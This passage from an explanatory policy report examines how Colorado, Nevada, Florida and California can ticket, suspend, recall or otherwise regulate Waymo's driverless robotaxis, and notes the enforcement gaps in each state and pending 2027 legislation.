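Mendez spoke for the State Patrol, but the Denver Police Department handles moving violations in the city. Brent Weisberg, a spokesman for Denver's Department of Public Safety, could find no moving violations issued to Waymo. He did not tell the newspaper whether city police could issue one. When the Denver Post asked in late 2025 how officers would deal with a driverless car, the police were not available to comment, according to the version of the article in Government Technology. City police would probably have the same problem as the troopers, because they rely on the same state traffic code.

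Waymo's clean record in August is therefore weak evidence that its cars drove well. The Denver Post's earlier search of court records is slightly better evidence because it covered months when police could ticket the cars' human drivers.

Parking tickets are simpler because Denver can trace an illegally parked Waymo to its owner through the license plate, and it doesn't matter who parked it. Speed and red-light cameras also identify cars by their plates, so they might let the city fine Waymo for some moving violations, depending on how the camera rules treat an owner who can truthfully say nobody was driving.

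A traffic fine would mean little to a company of Waymo's size, but a record of violations could matter more. A human driver who collects enough tickets can lose their license. Colorado does not license Waymo's system to drive, but the 2017 act protects only a system that is "capable of complying" with the law. A series of tickets for the same mistake would help show that the system does not meet that standard. Without tickets, anyone trying to prove this has to rely on crash reports, videos and news stories.

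### What Colorado lawmakers are considering for 2027

On 4 December 2026, Doerfler reported for the public radio station KUNC that state lawmakers were considering how police could ticket a driverless car and whether disabled passengers need assistance getting in. KUNC tagged the story with the 2027 legislative session and the name of Jenny Willford, a state legislator, so she is probably involved. No bill text or committee record is readily available for either idea, so it is too early to know whether a ticket would go to the vehicle's owner or the company running the service, how large the fines would be, or whether repeated violations would have further consequences.

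Legislators had a chance to start on this before Waymo's launch. The Transportation Legislation Review Committee (2025), which oversees the state's transportation agencies and reviews traffic legislation, discussed automated driving, fatal crashes and passenger rail on 21 October 2025. The first bill the committee recommended for 2026 was about electronic vehicle records.

The Colorado General Assembly (2017) found in its 2017 act that automated driving would help elderly and disabled people reach essential goods and services. Kay Kelly of the state transportation department made a similar argument at the October 2025 hearing, according to The Sum & Substance. But a driverless car has nobody to fold a wheelchair into the trunk or guide a blind passenger to the door, so the service will not reach any disabled passengers who cannot board without help.

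Colorado could easily copy Nevada's rule, which lets a company without an accessible car refer the passenger elsewhere, but this would do little for riders who need one. Colorado could go further by requiring accessible vehicles or help at the curb. The 2017 ban on separate standards for automated systems would not prevent this, because it binds state agencies and local governments, and the legislature can change its own laws.

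The industry may resist a ticketing law less than it resisted the two bills requiring humans in driverless trucks, because tickets could be sent to Waymo's office without requiring a human in the car. Skyler McKinley, a transportation policy official who works with the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, told The Sum & Substance that requiring a human aboard could drive companies away from Colorado, but he accepted that safety-focused guardrails were reasonable.

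The governor's position may change too. Jared Polis, who vetoed the 2025 truck bill, leaves office in January 2027 because of term limits, so his successor will decide on any robotaxi bill that passes next year.

Lawmakers could also reuse parts of the 2026 truck bill. It made a violation a class A traffic infraction, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. The requirement was set to expire on 1 September 2031, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles*. The State Patrol was to report on the safety effects ten months earlier. A similar trial period in a robotaxi law would give legislators some Colorado evidence before they made the rules permanent.

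### Who is the driver in Nevada and Florida?

Nevada law treats the automated driving system as performing the driver's physical acts. A robotaxi permit does not excuse the company from traffic law, because under section 706B.070 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, the permit chapter does not exempt anyone from the laws on operating a motor vehicle.

Neither provision makes clear who should receive the ticket. A Las Vegas officer who stopped an empty Waymo would presumably cite the company, which could dispute that it was the driver. Nevada's 2012 regulation put the duty to obey traffic law on the car's operator. That rule is hard to apply to a fleet that accepts ride requests and sets off by itself, though it made sense when a licensed person switched on the system for a trip.

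Florida law is more explicit about who is driving. The automated driving system is the legal operator whenever it is engaged, even if a passenger is aboard. This protects the passenger but does little to help a police officer, because software cannot pay a fine or appear in court.

If Tampa police ticketed Waymo as the owner, the city could argue that fining the system must mean fining the company that runs it, since otherwise the traffic laws would have no effect on driverless cars. Waymo could reply that a court should not punish a company the Legislature did not name. The 2019 act gives that reply some support because it lets the owner, or someone acting for the owner, contact the police after a crash. The Legislature therefore considered the owner's role after a crash but did not clearly make the owner responsible for tickets.

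### California's notices of noncompliance

California legislators tried to close this gap with Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law due to apply from 1 July 2026. It lets a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the car's manufacturer. California's rules use "manufacturer" for the company that equips the car to drive itself, so the notice for an Ojai would go to Waymo, not Zeekr.

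The notice carries no fine, but the company has to pass it on to the California DMV, which controls its permit to drive. This makes a notice more like a complaint to a licensing body than a speeding ticket. For a company that can easily afford fines, a notice could be a stronger incentive than a fine, but only if the DMV looks for patterns and acts on them. One notice about an illegal turn may have no visible result.

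AB 1777 also requires companies to give emergency crews a way to speak to their staff, and to direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an official request. Colorado's 2017 act has no comparable requirement. Weisberg told The Colorado Sun that Denver's fire department was due to train with Waymo in August to reduce the risk of a car getting in its way, but the newspaper's account does not mention any legal deadline for moving one.

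There is no readily available count of the notices California police have issued since July, so it is too early to judge whether the notices change how the cars drive.

### Nevada's narrow power to punish a robotaxi company

The Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA), which approved Waymo's paid service, has limited power to penalize it. Under section 706B.280 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, the NTA can suspend or revoke a company's permit, fine it up to $100,000 per violation, or do both. The NTA can impose these penalties only for willful violations that endanger public safety "in a manner unrelated to" chapter 482A, the law on driverless cars.

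Most driving errors would not meet the first condition. If a Waymo runs a red light because its system misreads the signal, the company has not broken the rule willfully. That would change if Waymo knew about the fault and kept sending the cars out, but the NTA would still have to satisfy the second condition. A fault in the driving system falls under chapter 482A, which the Nevada DMV administers.

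Another section forbids a company to send passengers a car that does not comply with chapter 482A. A company that knowingly did so would be willfully breaking a rule that the NTA administers, but the danger would come from matters that section 706B.280 excludes. On a literal reading, the NTA could not fine the company or suspend its permit for that violation.

The case for a penalty would be clearer if a company gave first responders an emergency number and knowingly left it unanswered. That would break a condition of the August approval and could endanger people, however well the company's cars drove. When setting the fine, the NTA would have to consider the company's size, the severity of the violation, any good-faith effort to fix it and any previous violations. The maximum applies to each violation, so a company that kept breaking the rule could owe much more than $100,000.

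The narrow wording also weakens rules that do not involve public safety. A company could file its crash report late or fail to tell a wheelchair user about another provider without endangering anyone, so section 706B.280 would not allow a fine for either. The chapter also rules out criminal penalties.

The same problem affects the condition that Waymo get the NTA's approval before enlarging its service area. If Waymo expanded without asking, the violation would be willful, but the NTA would still have to show that the expansion endangered the public for some reason other than the driving technology. That would be difficult if the cars drove safely in the new area. This section therefore does little to help the NTA enforce its orders, though the agency may have other ways to do so.

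The Nevada DMV is the main state agency for dealing with a driverless car that drives badly. The state can impose penalties if a company's self-certification is false, but a few bad stops might not prove that.

It is unclear how the DMV would withdraw an operations certificate from a fleet already in service. If the DMV found that the cars no longer complied with chapter 482A, paid rides would have to stop too, because the company could not legally connect passengers to them. So the DMV has more influence over the ride business than the NTA has over the driving.

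In practice, the DMV would have trouble finding out about a fault. Without crash reports from the paid service, it would mostly have to rely on the police, federal regulators, the news and the company itself.

### Colorado and Florida: little to suspend

Colorado's 2017 act allows the State Patrol to impound or immobilize a vehicle if there is probable cause to believe that someone used it without state approval to test an automated driving system that cannot obey the law. To get the vehicle released, the person responsible must obtain approval or sign an affidavit that they intend to stop using the system without approval. Lying in the affidavit would be perjury, although the unapproved testing is only a class B traffic infraction.

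This power would be hard to use against Waymo. An officer would need reason to believe that the system was incapable of obeying the law, and seeing one car make a mistake would not be enough. The power also covers only testing, and Waymo could argue that a commercial service is not a test. A court might well reject that argument, because it would be strange to ban a company from testing an incapable system but let it sell rides in one. Still, the legislature wrote the impound power for experimental vehicles, and a trooper who used it to seize a Waymo in regular service would be taking a considerable legal risk.

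The Colorado Public Utilities Commission (PUC) regulates paid rides. Its *Passenger Carrier FAQs* explains that certificates for common carriers and permits for contract carriers stay active unless "revoked, suspended, cancelled, or abandoned". Charter buses and luxury limousines are in a separate group, whose fares the PUC does not regulate. It is unclear which permit Waymo holds, so the exact grounds for suspending it are also unclear.

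The PUC could most easily act if Waymo broke a rule that applies to every carrier, such as by letting its insurance lapse. Suspending Waymo for bad driving would be harder but might be possible. The 2017 act bars agencies from setting different driving standards for automated systems, so the PUC would have to show that it would treat a taxi company with the same record of violations the same way. Even then, a suspension would stop only the passenger service, and Waymo could keep driving empty cars around Denver.

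Florida has even less to suspend, because it never issued Waymo a permit to drive or to carry passengers. The state could argue that a car no longer met the conditions for registration, for example because its system could not obey traffic law, but the sections of Florida law on driverless cars do not provide for an investigation or hearing to decide that. A lapse in the required $1 million of insurance would be easier to prove.

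Tampa cannot make up for the lack of state powers, because Florida bars local governments from imposing their own requirements on these cars. Tampa police can treat a Waymo blocking a road like any other stopped car, but removing it does not affect the rest of the fleet. In practice, Waymo has the most direct control over whether its Tampa service stops.

### California's power to suspend or narrow a permit

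In October 2023, California's DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of Cruise's cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver had knocked her into the car's path. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, and General Motors ended its robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV's November 2026 ban on Waymo was narrower, covering only freeways. A regulator that can only shut down an entire service may hesitate until something terrible happens. Acting early is easier when the regulator can bar the service from one type of road while people still use it to get to work.

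Waymo chose to extend the restriction to other markets, so officials there did not have to prove anything or use their own powers. The company could have continued operating without the restriction wherever local law allowed.

A DMV suspension can also stop paid rides, because a company's authority to carry passengers, granted by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), depends on its DMV permit. The CPUC can impose its own penalties, and it fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information about the 2023 crash. That fine was small compared with the cost of losing the permit.

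| | After a driverless car breaks a traffic rule | Stopping the driving | Stopping paid rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Police can send the company a notice, without a fine | DMV can suspend or narrow the permit | CPUC can suspend passenger authority |
| Nevada | Unclear who receives the ticket | DMV has authority, but the procedure for a fleet in service is unclear | NTA can suspend the permit only for certain willful violations |
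| Colorado | State Patrol can stop the car but not cite the company | State Patrol can impound cars in unapproved tests of incapable systems | PUC can suspend some permits; Waymo's type is unclear |
| Florida | The system is the operator; unclear who pays | No driving permit to suspend | No passenger permit to suspend |

### Federal recalls and warnings

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act in all four states when a pattern of bad driving points to a defect. For example, CBS News' *Tesla, Waymo execs defend self-driving cars before Senate committee* reports that NHTSA found that faulty software could make Waymo's cars pass a stopped school bus even when its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Federal regulators were also investigating several such incidents in Texas.

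Police would normally ticket a human driver for passing a school bus. When a robotaxi does the same, the mistake can also be a defect in the software that every car in the fleet uses. Waymo recalled its software over this problem in December 2025. The work-zone recall that the Las Vegas taxi companies cited in their challenge also involved a fleet-wide software defect.

A software recall can fix every car without a garage visit, so it is a better remedy than a ticket for a repeated error. But establishing a defect takes time, and cars can usually stay on the road in the meantime. At the Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that "right now we have the Wild West" and called for some rules of the road.

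Recalls are less suited to cases where an unusual event nearby causes a car to block an ambulance. After the July 4 fireworks in San Francisco, some Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic for hours, and crews had to tow them after their batteries died, according to a New York Times story summarized by The Colorado Sun. A few drove over exploding fireworks. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that those jams and the cars' failures during the city's power outage had prompted public scrutiny.

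In July 2026 NHTSA warned companies about robotaxis obstructing first responders. A warning does not impose a penalty or suspend a service. Later that month, San Francisco leaders supported Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, according to ABC7 San Francisco. The bill's proposed national standards would matter most in Colorado and Florida, which have few powers of their own over a company whose cars repeatedly obstruct first responders.

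For now, clearing stuck cars from the road depends largely on Waymo's staff, with crews in every operating area who can switch a car to manual control and drive it away. This can work well for one car on a Denver street, but clearing dozens that stop at once, as in San Francisco, would take much longer.

### Enforcement since the launches

There are no readily available reports of fines, suspensions or serious crashes involving Waymo's public service in Las Vegas, Denver or Tampa between the September launches and early December 2026. This is mildly encouraging, but the services are only about three months old and started with small fleets. The lack of penalties is weaker evidence of safety than the lack of reported serious crashes, because Colorado troopers cannot ticket the company and Florida has no permit to suspend.

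Police cited the human driver in the August crash for following too closely, Westword reported. It is the best-documented ticket from a Waymo collision in Denver.
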